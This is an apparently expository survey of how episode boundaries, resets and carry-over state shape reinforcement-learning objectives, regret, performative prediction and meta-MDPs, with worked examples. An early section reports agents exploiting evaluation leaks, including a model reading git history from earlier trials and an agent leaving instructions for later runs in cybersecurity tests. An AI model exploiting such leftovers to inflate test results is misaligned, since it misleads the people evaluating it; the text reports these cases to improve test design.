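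Even a reset that restores the right things can come too early. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed sequences of tool calls in pairs of runs. The first run asked a shared service to store a value, which it did after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. The second run began by resetting the value. In all 150 pairs with a delay, the service stored the first run's value after this reset, which changed the second run's score. In the 50 pairs without a delay, the reset overwrote the first run's value, so the first run had no effect on the second. When they waited for the operation to finish before restoring and checking the value, the first run had no effect in any of 200 pairs. They built the system to have this problem, so these counts don't indicate how common it is in real tests.

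Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent tests. They found clear statements of what was reset or deliberately kept for eight tests, but clear evidence that runs could count as separate trials for only three. For six, they found no explanation of what happens to operations still unfinished when a run ends. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the tests may have undocumented safeguards.

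### Runs that used traces of earlier runs

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports such a leak in the company's own tests, where its language model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history from previous trials. Git is a program that records changes to code, so the history can show a later run what an earlier one did. The post doesn't give the size of the advantage.

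Casheekar and Tangirala cite an August 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The report describes an incident during cybersecurity tests in which an agent left behind instructions and other material that agents in later runs found and used. Testers normally keep the model fixed during an evaluation, so this kind of dependence comes from the environment rather than from training.

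Such dependence can make test results misleading. Anthropic describes a measure of reliability called pass^k, the probability that k trials all succeed. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and the trials are independent, three trials all succeed with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. If leftover state makes all three succeed or fail together, that probability rises to 75%, even though the success rate per trial is the same.

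Casheekar and Tangirala suggest that testers who can't restore the environment after every run either model the connection between runs or treat connected runs as one unit. In their experiment, grouping connected runs turned 400 runs into 200 pairs. The first run of a pair still affected the second, but no pair affected another. The same approach works for a robot that performs many tasks between resets, because the stretches between resets are independent under a fixed policy, even though the tasks within them aren't.

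### Four combinations of boundaries

The table gives one example of each combination. When Claude could read the history of earlier trials, each trial still had its own score, but there was no reset between trials, so the test belonged in the top right cell instead of the top left.

| | Reset | No reset |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective boundary** | Chess: the result is final and the players set the pieces up again | Carry-over game: each choice has its own return but determines the next state |
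| **No objective boundary** | Walking robots in the continuing tasks of Wan and colleagues: the simulator resets them after a fall, but later rewards still count | Managing a warehouse's inventory: unsold stock remains and all later rewards count |

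## Per-episode returns in a process that never resets

A per-episode return needs only a start state and an objective boundary. If the cleaning robot's days end at midnight, we can write V(s) for its expected return over a day that begins with the house in state s. V(s) is the same whether a person put the house in state s or the robot left it that way the night before.

Comparing two policies is harder, because each policy has a separate V(s) for every start state. One robot might do better in a house with a dirty kitchen and another in a house with a dirty hall. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, point out that a state-by-state comparison gives only a partial order, in which some pairs of policies have no winner. If the agent can choose a separate action for every state, at least one policy is best from all states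 at once. But a neural network can represent only some policies, and usually none of those is best everywhere. To rank them all, we can average over start states:

J = Σ μ(s)·V(s)

Here μ(s) is the weight of start state s, and the weights add up to 1. The ranking depends on where the weights come from.

### Three rules for weighting start states

- Take each start state as it comes. Every morning, the best policy is the one with the highest V(s) for the house as it is, and all other states have a weight of 0.
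- Fix a reference distribution. A designer could use a survey of a thousand homes, or the states in which an earlier robot left the house. The weights are the same for every policy.
- Use the distribution that the policy itself produces. The weight of a state is the share of days that begin in it in the long run, so a robot that sweeps crumbs under the sofa begins more of its days with crumbs there.

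If the house reset every night (Huang's homogeneity condition), every policy would produce the same start-state distribution. Without resets, the choice of rule can reverse the ranking of policies, as it does in the carry-over game. If the agent cooperates with probability p, its expected reward is −1/2 − p/2 after a defection and 1/2 − p/2 after a cooperation.

| Weighting rule | Average return | Best p |
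|---|---|---|
| Start state as it comes | −1/2 − p/2 or 1/2 − p/2 | 0 |
| Fixed probability q that the last choice was to cooperate | q − 1/2 − p/2 | 0 |
| The policy's own distribution, so q = p | p/2 − 1/2 | 1 |

Defecting is better from both start states, so the problem of partial orders does not arise in this game. A fixed value of q adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it cannot make cooperation better. Cooperation is better only when q rises with p.

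The same reversal can occur with longer episodes. *Generalized Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson, 2019) describes an environment with two loops that meet in a state A, where the agent chooses which to take. With a discount of 0.6, the first state on the inner loop has a value of about 5 and the first on the outer loop about 3.6, so the inner loop looks better from A. It is also better under an objective that weights states by a fixed reference distribution, and under one that ends the return whenever the agent comes back to A. But the state with the highest value is further along the outer loop, and an agent that takes that loop keeps passing through it. The outer loop is therefore better under an objective that weights states by how often the agent visits them.

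Zhang and colleagues argue that performance in a continuing task should be judged using the distribution of states under the policy itself, because those are the states the agent will meet in use. Naik and colleagues similarly object to using the distribution of the first state, because a long-lived agent may never see those states again. A fixed reference distribution suits other purposes, such as choosing which cleaning robot to sell for use in homes it has never cleaned.

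A designer may also want to ignore the agent's influence on its start states. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends news articles and earns reward for predicting what users will click. It can improve its predictions, or it can make its users easier to predict, for example by driving some of them away. Both raise its average reward over the users it ends up with. If the average is taken over a fixed distribution of users instead, driving users away doesn't raise it.

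The rules can agree when the return extends further into the future. *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (2024) finds that if the process has a unique long-run distribution and γ is close enough to 1, optimizing under a fixed weighting also improves performance in use. In the carry-over game, the next episode's gain of 1 outweighs the immediate loss of 1/2 whenever γ exceeds 1/2. Cooperation is then best from both start states and therefore under all three rules. However, once the return includes the next episode's reward, there is no longer an objective boundary between the two episodes.

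### How the gradient splits

Most methods for training neural networks change the policy in small steps, so it helps to see how the disagreement appears in a single step. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters. Under the policy's own distribution, both the weights and the returns depend on θ:

J(θ) = Σ μ_θ(s)·V_θ(s)

By the product rule of calculus, the gradient has two parts:

∇J = Σ μ_θ(s)·∇V_θ(s) + Σ V_θ(s)·∇μ_θ(s)

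The sum with ∇V measures how a small change in the policy affects the return within an episode, with the start states held fixed. The sum with ∇μ measures how the same change affects later start states, weighted by the return available from each. For the cleaning robot, washing the dishes before midnight contributes to the first sum if the day's reward depends on clean dishes, and to the second if the next day's return is higher when the kitchen starts clean.

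In the carry-over game, we can use the cooperation probability p itself as the parameter. Raising p lowers the expected reward at a rate of 1/2 from either start state, so the within-episode part is

p·(−1/2) + (1 − p)·(−1/2) = −1/2

Raising p also makes "cooperated last time" more common and "defected last time" less common, both at a rate of 1. The start-state part is therefore

(1/2 − p/2)·(+1) + (−1/2 − p/2)·(−1) = +1

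The total gradient is +1/2, which is also the slope of p/2 − 1/2 in the table. Fixing the reference distribution removes the +1 and leaves −1/2. Neither gradient changes sign as p varies, so following the first leads to full cooperation and following the second leads to full defection.

Occasional resets give values in between. Sharma and colleagues model a person who sometimes intervenes by letting the next state come from the start-state distribution with probability ε and from the environment's ordinary dynamics with probability 1 − ε. If we apply this to the carry-over game, the agent's choice carries over only with probability 1 − ε. The start-state part shrinks to 1 − ε and the total becomes

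−1/2 + (1 − ε) = 1/2 − ε

Cooperation is better as long as fewer than half of the episodes begin with a reset.

Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of mixture as an objective. Its parameter ranges from 0, which gives a fixed reference distribution, to 1, which gives the policy's own distribution. They report that a value of 0.6 was enough to produce a different solution than 0 in the two-loop environment, and that only 0.2 was enough in simulated robot tasks.

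The start-state part of the gradient can be much harder to measure than in the carry-over game, where the start-state distribution adjusts fully after one episode. In a house, a small change in cleaning habits may take months to show up in the state of the carpets. The objective a designer has in mind does not determine which part of the gradient a learning algorithm estimates in practice.

### Episodic regret and policy regret

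Theorists often judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, which is how much less total return it gets than the best policy would. In a process without resets, this definition doesn't specify which states the best policy starts its episodes from.

Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, let an adversary pick the start state of every episode. If s_k is the start state of episode k, the regret over K episodes is

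Regret(K) = Σ [V\*(s_k) − V_k(s_k)]

where V\* is the best possible expected return from that state and V_k is the expected return of the learner's policy. Both policies start from the same s_k. Jin and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, has a regret that grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero.

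*Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret* (2020) also has an adversary pick the start states, and *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) allows either an adversary or a fixed distribution. Jin and colleagues switch to a fixed distribution when they ask how many samples an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy.

An adversary could always start the next episode in the state where the last one ended, so a guarantee against all adversaries also covers a process without resets. But the guarantee treats each start state as given, even when the agent's own choices produced it. In the carry-over game, an agent that always defects has zero regret, and each cooperation adds 1/2 to the regret. Jin and colleagues assume that the learner sees the state, so suppose the agent sees its last choice. Their guarantee then implies that the algorithm cooperates in a share of episodes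 that shrinks to zero, so its average reward falls towards −1/2. An agent that always cooperates has a regret of K/2 but an average reward close to 0.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identified this problem in a more general setting, where a player repeatedly chooses an action and each loss may also depend on all the player's earlier actions. Ordinary regret replaces the current action with an alternative but keeps the earlier actions unchanged. Arora and colleagues observe that this describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another. Ordinary regret also allows an algorithm to achieve low regret by making the alternatives look bad. The defector in the carry-over game does this, because its previous defection would lower a cooperator's reward too.

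They propose *policy regret*, which compares the player's loss with the loss it would have had if it had played the alternative from the start. Over K episodes of the carry-over game with a random initial state, the expected totals are

always defect: 0 − (K − 1)/2
always cooperate: −1/2 + 0

The defector's policy regret is the difference, K/2 − 1, or 49 after 100 episodes. In the long run this is 1/2 per episode.

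Low policy regret is not always achievable. Arora and colleagues consider an adversary that looks only at the player's first action and, if it was a particular one, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. Any algorithm takes some first action with positive probability, and the adversary can punish that one. The expected policy regret then grows linearly with the number of rounds, while the ordinary regret is zero because the player's later actions do not affect the losses. A robot that can break something irreplaceable on its first day faces a similar problem.

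Policy regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds T if the adversary's memory is limited to the last m actions. Arora and colleagues take any algorithm with low ordinary regret, make it repeat each chosen action for a block of rounds, and give it only the average loss over the block as feedback. Actions from earlier blocks affect at most the first m rounds of a block, so in a long block most of the loss comes from the repeated action. For a choice among a fixed set of actions, this gives a policy regret that grows with T^(2/3), compared with about T^(1/2) for ordinary regret.

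The carry-over game has a memory of one action, so we can work out how long a block must be. From the same start state, a block of n cooperations earns (n − 2)/2 more than a block of n defections:

| Episodes in a block | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | +1/2 |
| 10 | +4 |

With blocks of three or more, even an algorithm that treats the start of each block as given favors cooperation. The method effectively moves the objective's boundaries further apart and keeps the agent's choice fixed between them.

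More recent work applies policy regret to whole episodes against an adaptive opponent. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) lets the opponent's policy in each episode depend on the learner's last m policies. If the learner keeps the same policy for m episodes, the opponent's response becomes constant. Policy regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy, played against the response that policy would have produced. The game's state can reset fully between episodes while the opponent's memory carries over. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that unlimited memory remains a problem. If the opponent responds forever to the learner's first policy, the learner can have zero ordinary regret and still do much worse than it would have with a different first policy.

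### Stable and optimal policies

A similar split appears in research on predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a borrower's risk of default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's model therefore affects the data the bank later uses to test and retrain it.

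One goal is for a model to be *performatively optimal*, which means that no other model has a lower average error when each is tested on the data it produces. Another is for it to be *performatively stable*, which means that no other model has a lower average error on the data this model produces. Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model. A bank that retrained regularly could therefore reach a stable model and see no reason to change it.

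Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a label X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and its prediction shifts the coin's actual bias. Their formulas have two constants. If we set both to 0.2, the actual probability of heads is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, and the results for X = 1 are as follows (those for X = −1 mirror them):

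| | θ | Predicted probability | Actual probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.1833 |

The stable model predicts the probability correctly, while the optimal model exaggerates it. The exaggeration pushes the coin further from 50–50, which makes the outcome easier to guess. Retraining would remove the exaggeration, because a more accurate prediction has a lower error on the existing data.

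Stability depends only on the part of the gradient that holds the data fixed, while optimality depends on the total gradient. In the carry-over game, always defecting is the only stable policy, but it is also the worst policy, since the average return p/2 − 1/2 is lowest at p = 0. Always cooperating is optimal.

Stable and optimal models are often much closer than this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they lie near each other if the data respond gradually to changes in the model and the error function curves upwards strongly enough. This result doesn't apply to the carry-over game, because the return there is linear in p. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes one problem in which methods for finding stable models converge to the worst model, and another in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*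 (2026) gives an example with an optimal model but no stable one, and notes that the sudden jumps behind such cases are common when people act on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends both definitions to policies. The start-state distribution stays fixed, but the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the agent's policy. The paper's simplest example has one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the agent takes *a* with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for *a* and 1/2 + εθ for *b*, where ε is a small constant, so taking *a* some of the time raises the reward for *b*.

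With ε = 0.2, an agent that always takes action b earns 0.5 per step. This policy is stable because both actions pay 0.5 when the agent never takes a. An agent that takes action a 25% of the time earns 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, an average of 0.525 per step. If it then retrained as if those rewards were fixed, it would stop taking a, and the reward for b would fall back to 0.5.

Methods based on repeated retraining find stable policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate how the return changes when the policy and its environment change together, and prove that their method reaches an approximately optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly, that the agent visit every state often enough, and that an added reward for random behaviour be large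 compared with the environment's response.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that stability depends on how one weights states. In its setting, an agent draws a policy at random at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy. An alternative policy is evaluated in the same environment, which does not respond to the alternative. *Local* stability weights possible improvements by how often the current policies visit each state, and *global* stability weights them by how often the alternative would. An agent can therefore be locally stable simply because it seldom visits the states where a different policy would do better. An algorithm can reach local stability no matter how abruptly the environment responds. Global stability is harder to reach, and in one of the paper's examples every mixture of policies falls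 short of it by at least a fixed amount.

### Lost lives in Atari games

One of the best-known experiments in reinforcement learning used objective boundaries without resets. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from screen images. In many of these games, the player has several lives. During training, each lost life counted as the end of an episode, although the game continued with the next life.

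In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and loses a life by missing the ball. Destroyed bricks stay destroyed in the next life. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, point out that an agent that played well therefore begins its next life with fewer bricks than one that played badly, so the start-state distribution depends on the policy. They conclude that the process is no longer Markovian, although it still is if the state includes the bricks. In either case, losing a life does not reset the process.

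Roderick and colleagues rebuilt DQN and trained it for 50 million steps both with and without episode boundaries at lost lives. In Breakout, the average score rose much faster with the boundaries. Without them, it reached similar levels about halfway through training but varied much more. In Seaquest, a more complex game with longer episodes, the version with boundaries did significantly better throughout. Their comparison covers only two games, but they consider the boundaries essential for matching DQN's original results.

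Roderick and colleagues explain that nearly all Atari rewards are positive, so an agent whose return ends with each life learns early to stay alive. They find it hard to imagine a situation in which the best policy would give up a life. Human players usually know to stay alive the first time they play.

Ending the episode when a life is lost can still give the wrong credit for actions whose effects last into the next life. The best strategy in Breakout is to break through the side of the wall so that the ball can bounce above it. A player who opens such a gap just before dropping the ball may benefit from it only in the next life, and the return for the present life doesn't include that benefit. Maximizing the score in each life would also maximize the total if the game had a fixed number of lives and every life began afresh, but in Breakout the gap remains. Tests of DQN count the score of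 the whole game, so the training and test objectives differ.

Roderick and colleagues also object that a lost life is a strong hint that other tasks may not provide. A robot in an ordinary room has no counter that drops when it makes a serious mistake. Atari software now usually lets the user choose whether each lost life ends the training episode. This option is off by default in Gymnasium's preprocessing tool. It is on by default in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of learning algorithms, where the game itself resets only after the last life.

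### Robots trained without resets

A robot learning to close a door can practise again only if someone reopens the door or the robot learns to open it. Sharma and colleagues call learning without regular resets *autonomous reinforcement learning*. In their formal model, the environment draws a start state only once, at the beginning of training. At each step after that, the learning algorithm receives the history so far and outputs an action to take now and its current best guess at a good policy. The action can differ from the one that policy would choose, because the robot may need to do something unhelpful now in order to learn.

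Their *deployment* criterion, the formal version of testing a cleaning robot on a messy home, judges the best guess. At each step t of training, it asks how well the current policy π_t would do from a fresh start state, and adds up the shortfalls from the optimal policy π\*:

Σ [J(π\*) − J(π_t)]

Here J is the expected discounted return from the original start-state distribution. These tests are hypothetical for training, because the learner gets no data from them and its own environment doesn't reset. The *continuing* criterion, which corresponds to how clean the home stays, measures the average reward the robot actually collects, including while it explores, instead of evaluating the best guess.

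The deployment criterion therefore uses a fixed reference distribution, while the continuing criterion uses the states the learner produces. In the carry-over game with a random start state and a discount of 0, the deployment criterion favours defection and the continuing criterion favours cooperation.

Sharma and colleagues compared several algorithms on six simulated tasks, with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table gives their results for moving a mug to a target and closing a door. "Deployed" is the final policy's success from fresh start states (maximum 1), and "lifetime" is the average reward per step during training.

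| Algorithm | Mug, deployed | Mug, lifetime | Door, deployed | Door, lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 0.32 | 0.012 | 0.00 | 0.373 |
| Forward-backward: also learns to return to the start | 0.94 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.329 |
| R3L: alternates the task with a search for new states | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.369 |
| VaPRL: creates its own curriculum | 0.98 | 0.009 | 0.94 | 0.574 |
| Standard algorithm with frequent resets | 0.80 | – | 1.00 | – |

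On the mug task, the standard algorithm had the worst final policy but the highest lifetime reward. Sharma and colleagues explain that its agent is rewarded for staying at the goal, while the other algorithms make the agent leave the goal to practise. The two criteria don't always conflict. On the door task, VaPRL had by far the highest lifetime reward and a final success rate of 94%.

The algorithms still depended heavily on resets in harder tasks. In a peg-insertion task, the final policy succeeded every time after training with frequent resets, but at most 2% of the time without them. The algorithms also made no progress on a kitchen task with several appliances.

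In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues examined whether ending the return could replace resetting the environment. They trained a standard algorithm on a simulated running cheetah and a simulated fish, and increased the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to as many as 200,000. Performance fell sharply on both. They then ended the return every 1,000 steps without resetting the environment, by using only the immediate reward as the learning target at those steps. This largely solved the problem for the cheetah, which can keep improving its stride wherever it is, but not for the fish, which has to reach a goal and then move away from it before it can practise again.

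The learners also spent their time in different places. Without frequent resets, the gripper in the mug task drifted towards the corners of the table, and the peg often got stuck around the box with the hole. This makes learning harder, but it can produce policies that work from more start states. When Sharma and colleagues tested the mug policies from start states spread evenly over the table, performance dropped by 37.4% for the policy trained with frequent resets, 14.3% for the forward-backward policy and 2% for VaPRL. The apparent advantage of one training method over another therefore depends on the reference distribution.

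Rare resets remained a problem for the larger robot-control models that Wu and colleagues trained in 2026. In *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, Nguyen and Cheng (2023) gave what they describe as the first reset-free algorithm with a proof that it works. Each episode begins where the last one ended, unless the robot has reached a state from which a person would have to rescue it. They measure the number of rescues and the regret against the best policy that never needs one. Both grow only with the square root of the number of episodes, so their averages per episode shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that the environment has a particular mathematical structure and that some policy can avoid rescue from every start state.

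Nguyen and Cheng measure regret from whatever start states the learner produces, so in principle a robot could have low regret because it had put itself where no policy could do well. They rule out the worst cases by treating every bad state where the robot could get stuck as one that requires a rescue. This covers a robot that has fallen over or knocked its only block off the table, but not a house that is merely dirtier than it would have been under a better policy, because nobody would step in to reset it.

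## Meta-MDPs, which treat the whole run as one decision process

If we measure each episode's regret from its own start state, a cleaning robot gets no credit for leaving the house tidy when the episode ends at midnight. One remedy is to make the start state part of a *meta-MDP*, a larger decision process in which each step is a whole episode of an underlying task. The robot's behaviour on Monday then counts as a single action, and the state of the house on Tuesday morning is part of the result.

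### Building a meta-MDP

| Part of an MDP | Its counterpart in the meta-MDP |
|---|---|
| State | The environment's carry-over state and the learner's own state (parameters, memory, stored data) |
| Action | A choice that governs the episode, such as a policy |
| Reward | The return of the episode |
| Transition | How the episode leaves the environment and the learner |

The meta-state has to include everything that affects later episodes. If the robot's learning algorithm stores old recordings and trains on them again, those recordings belong in the meta-state along with the crumbs under the sofa.

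If G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on are the returns of successive episodes, the agent's aim in the meta-MDP is to maximize the expected value of

G₁ + Γ·G₂ + Γ²·G₃ + …

where Γ (capital gamma) is a discount between episodes. It matters only if the agent's choices affect the next meta-state. A chess program that never learns, playing an opponent that never learns, faces the same meta-state before every game, so the best policy is the same for every Γ. This is also true if the meta-state changes regardless of what the agent does, as the seasons do.

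*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) applies this construction to games between learners, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The game resets before each episode, but the opponent keeps what it has learned and adjusts its policy after every episode to improve its own return. The meta-state consists of both players' latest policies, the meta-action is the agent's next policy, and the meta-reward is the agent's return in that episode. Learners that treat each other as fixed typically end up always defecting. Lu and colleagues instead trained an agent on its total return over 100 episodes. Against an ordinary learner, it learned a form of extortion, which makes cooperation the opponent's best response but gives the agent most of the benefit. When two such agents trained together, they learned to reciprocate.

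The meta-action can be a complete policy, but it can also be a rule for exploring, which leaves the rest of the behaviour to an ordinary learning algorithm, or an update rule, which determines how the learner changes after each experience. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) influences the updates through an artificial reward. An ordinary algorithm trains the agent on this reward within each episode, while an outer loop adjusts this reward to raise the agent's real reward over its lifetime. Other outer loops, such as population-based training, select among whole learners.

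### The carry-over game with a discount between episodes

If the agent can see its last choice, the carry-over game is a meta-MDP with two states, "cooperated last time" and "defected last time". Let V(C) and V(D) be the highest expected totals the agent can achieve from each. The last choice affects only the present reward, so V(C) is always V(D) + 1, while cooperating costs 1/2 now. The net advantage of cooperating is therefore

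−1/2 + Γ·[V(C) − V(D)] = Γ − 1/2

Cooperation is optimal above Γ = 1/2 and defection below it, the same threshold as for the discount γ earlier. Setting Γ = 0 gives the purely per-episode objective. Starting from "cooperated last time", an agent that always cooperates gets a total of 0, while one that always defects gets 1/3 at Γ = 0.25 and −1.5 at Γ = 0.8.

Occasional resets raise the threshold. If a reset comes before each episode with probability ε, cooperation is better when

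Γ·(1 − ε) > 1/2

At Γ = 0.8, this holds only if resets occur before fewer than 37.5% of episodes. A small chance of a reset therefore has the same effect on the agent's best choice as a slightly lower discount, although the reset changes the environment and the discount changes only the objective.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a discount factor between episodes to train language models on games and simulated shopping tasks. The model has up to three attempts at each task, always from the same initial state. With the default discount factor of 0.6, the return for an action in the first attempt includes 0.6 times the second attempt's return and 0.36 times the third's. A higher factor increases the reward for using the first attempt to gather information that improves later ones.

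### Other weights on episodes

A designer can also give each episode its own weight w_k and maximize the weighted sum of returns. In the carry-over game, cooperating in episode k costs w_k/2 and brings w_(k+1) in the next episode, so it pays whenever w_(k+1) is more than half of w_k. For a run of ten episodes:

| Objective | Weights | Best choices |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime return | 1 for every episode | Cooperate in episodes 1–9, defect in 10 |
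| Return from episode 6 on | 0 for episodes 1–5, then 1 | Anything in 1–4, cooperate in 5–9, defect in 10 |
| Final performance only | 0 for episodes 1–9, then 1 | Anything in 1–8, cooperate in 9, defect in 10 |

The agent defects in episode 10 under all three objectives because no later episode can benefit from cooperation. It must know the episode number to follow these plans, so the meta-state has to include that number.

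*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) expresses the choice with a number K, the first episode whose return counts. If K is the first episode of the run, the objective is the lifetime return, and if K is the last, only final performance counts. The episodes before K are a free exploration period, in which the agent can take risks that would sacrifice too much return later. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) uses one free episode and counts all the later ones. This suits a robot that can practise in a laboratory before delivery better than one that learns in someone's home, where breaking a vase in the first week costs the owner as much as breaking it later.

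The same training may still improve both final performance and lifetime return. Zheng and colleagues found that optimizing for lifetime return sometimes produced better episode returns than optimizing for episode return directly.

### A lifetime as one meta-episode

*A Meta-MDP Approach to Exploration for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Garcia and Thomas, 2019) uses a meta-MDP to learn how to explore. Many agents explore by occasionally taking a random action. Here, a second learner, the *advisor*, chooses that action instead. The agent starts afresh on every task, but the advisor keeps its policy from one task to the next.

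The procedure first draws a task at random from a family of related tasks. The agent then practises the task for a fixed number of episodes, using any learning algorithm. At each step of episode i, the agent takes the advisor's action with probability ε_i and its own action otherwise. The advisor's objective is the total reward over all episodes on the task, averaged over the family.

The meta-state is (s, i, c, M), where s is the state within the task, i is the episode number, c is the task and M is the agent's memory, including whatever determines its policy. It changes in three ways:

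- During an episode, s follows the rules of the task and the learning algorithm updates M.
- Between two episodes on the same task, s returns to a fresh start state and i goes up by one, but c stays the same and M carries over.
- After the last episode on a task, the procedure draws a new task independently of the old one and restores M to its initial contents.

Garcia and Thomas prove that this process is an MDP and that its optimal policy is the best exploration policy for the family of tasks. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can therefore train the advisor. Their meta-MDP runs on a finer timescale than the one described above. Each meta-step is a single step of the task, so the advisor can choose a different exploratory action each time. A meta-episode is the agent's whole lifetime on a task. The agent's return ends with each episode while the advisor's continues into the next,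 so the break between episodes is an objective boundary only for the agent.

They first tested the method on six versions of the cart with the hinged pole, which differed in masses, pole length and the force of each push. The agent practised each version for 1,000 episodes. After the advisor had trained for 500 rounds, the agent earned roughly 30% more reward over its lifetime than with random exploration. In another set of tasks, a simulated creature moved by switching eight actuators on and off. Some combinations were useless because their actuators pushed in opposite directions, and the advisor learned to choose these less often, even on new tasks.

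The advisor can also slow learning when the advisor itself has too little experience. In a driving simulator, Garcia and Thomas adapted a policy trained on one car to eight others with different masses and steering ranges. On the first half of the cars, the agent needed an average of 42 episodes with the advisor and 12 without it to stay in its lane for 1,000 steps. On the second half, it needed an average of 5 with the advisor and 18 without it.

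In a final test, the agents had 500 episodes to learn each of five new tasks per family. The table shows the average return over the last 50 episodes. All the agents used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. MAML is a competing method that learns initial parameters that let an agent adapt quickly.

| Task family | PPO alone | PPO with advisor | PPO with MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, two actions | 27.9 | 46.3 | 39.3 |
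| Creature with eight actuators | −751.4 | −632.0 | −669.9 |
| Pole balancing, continuous force | 30.0 | 438.1 | 267.8 |
| Hopper | 13.8 | 164.4 | 39.4 |
| Ant | −42.8 | 83.8 | 113.3 |

The advisor improved on PPO alone in every family and beat MAML in four of the five, although some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The probability of using the advisor's action started at 0.8 and shrank by 0.5% per episode, so in the last 50 episodes the advisor chose only about 7% of the actions and the agent's own policy chose the rest. Garcia and Thomas also ran the advisor alone on new tasks to check that it hadn't simply learned a policy that works well on every task. It did much worse than an agent trained for the task. The results show faster learning, but not that the agent would reach a better policy with unlimited practice.

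### Dependence through the environment or the learner

In Garcia and Thomas's experiments, the environment resets between episodes on the same task, and the episodes are linked only by the agent's memory, which makes the dependence *learner-carried*. In the carry-over game with a fixed policy, all the dependence is *environment-carried*.

| | Environment resets | Environment carries over |
|---|---|---|
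| **Learner stays fixed** | Chess between two programs that never learn | Carry-over game with a fixed probability of cooperating |
| **Learner changes** | Garcia and Thomas's agent on a single task | Cleaning robot that learns while it works in one house |

A true reset removes environment-carried dependence, and restoring the learner to its initial state removes learner-carried dependence. The cleaning robot needs both.

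With several learners, the classification depends on which learner's point of view we take. For Lu and colleagues' agent, the opponent is part of the environment, so the agent can influence later episodes through the opponent's learning, even though the game itself resets.

Language models can carry information between episodes without changing their parameters. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to maximize its successes over three episodes of a game. They reset the environment between episodes but left the full transcript in the model's input. On two unfamiliar games, the model succeeded in 55% and 59% of third episodes, compared with 45% and 21% for a model they trained on single episodes.

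### Beliefs about an unknown task

Sometimes only the agent's knowledge needs to carry over from one episode to the next. Suppose a delivery robot has a route that earns 0.5 per episode. A shortcut over a bridge would earn 1 if the bridge is strong enough and 0 if it isn't, and the robot believes there is a 30% chance that the bridge is strong enough. The bridge never changes, and the robot returns to the depot after every episode.

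Trying the bridge earns 0.3 on average, or 0.2 less than the usual route. But the robot then knows which route is better. It will earn 1 per episode with probability 0.3 and 0.5 with probability 0.7, an average of 0.65, which is 0.15 more than before. One later episode isn't enough to recover the cost, but two are, so the robot should try the bridge if it has at least three episodes left. In an endless run with a discount Γ between episodes, trying the bridge is worthwhile if

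0.15·Γ/(1 − Γ) > 0.2

which means that Γ has to exceed about 0.57. As with cooperation in the carry-over game, exploring costs something now and pays off later, and at Γ = 0 the robot never does it. The difference is that crossing the bridge changes the robot's belief and leaves the next start state as it was.

A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* generalizes this example. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) defines its state as a pair (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b is the agent's belief about the task's rewards and transition probabilities. After every step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update b with the new observation. The agent has access to its belief even though the true task is hidden, so the pair satisfies the Markov property. For N episodes of H steps each, the planning horizon is N × H steps, and the belief carries over when s resets. An optimal policy explores only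 to the extent that the information raises its expected return within that horizon.

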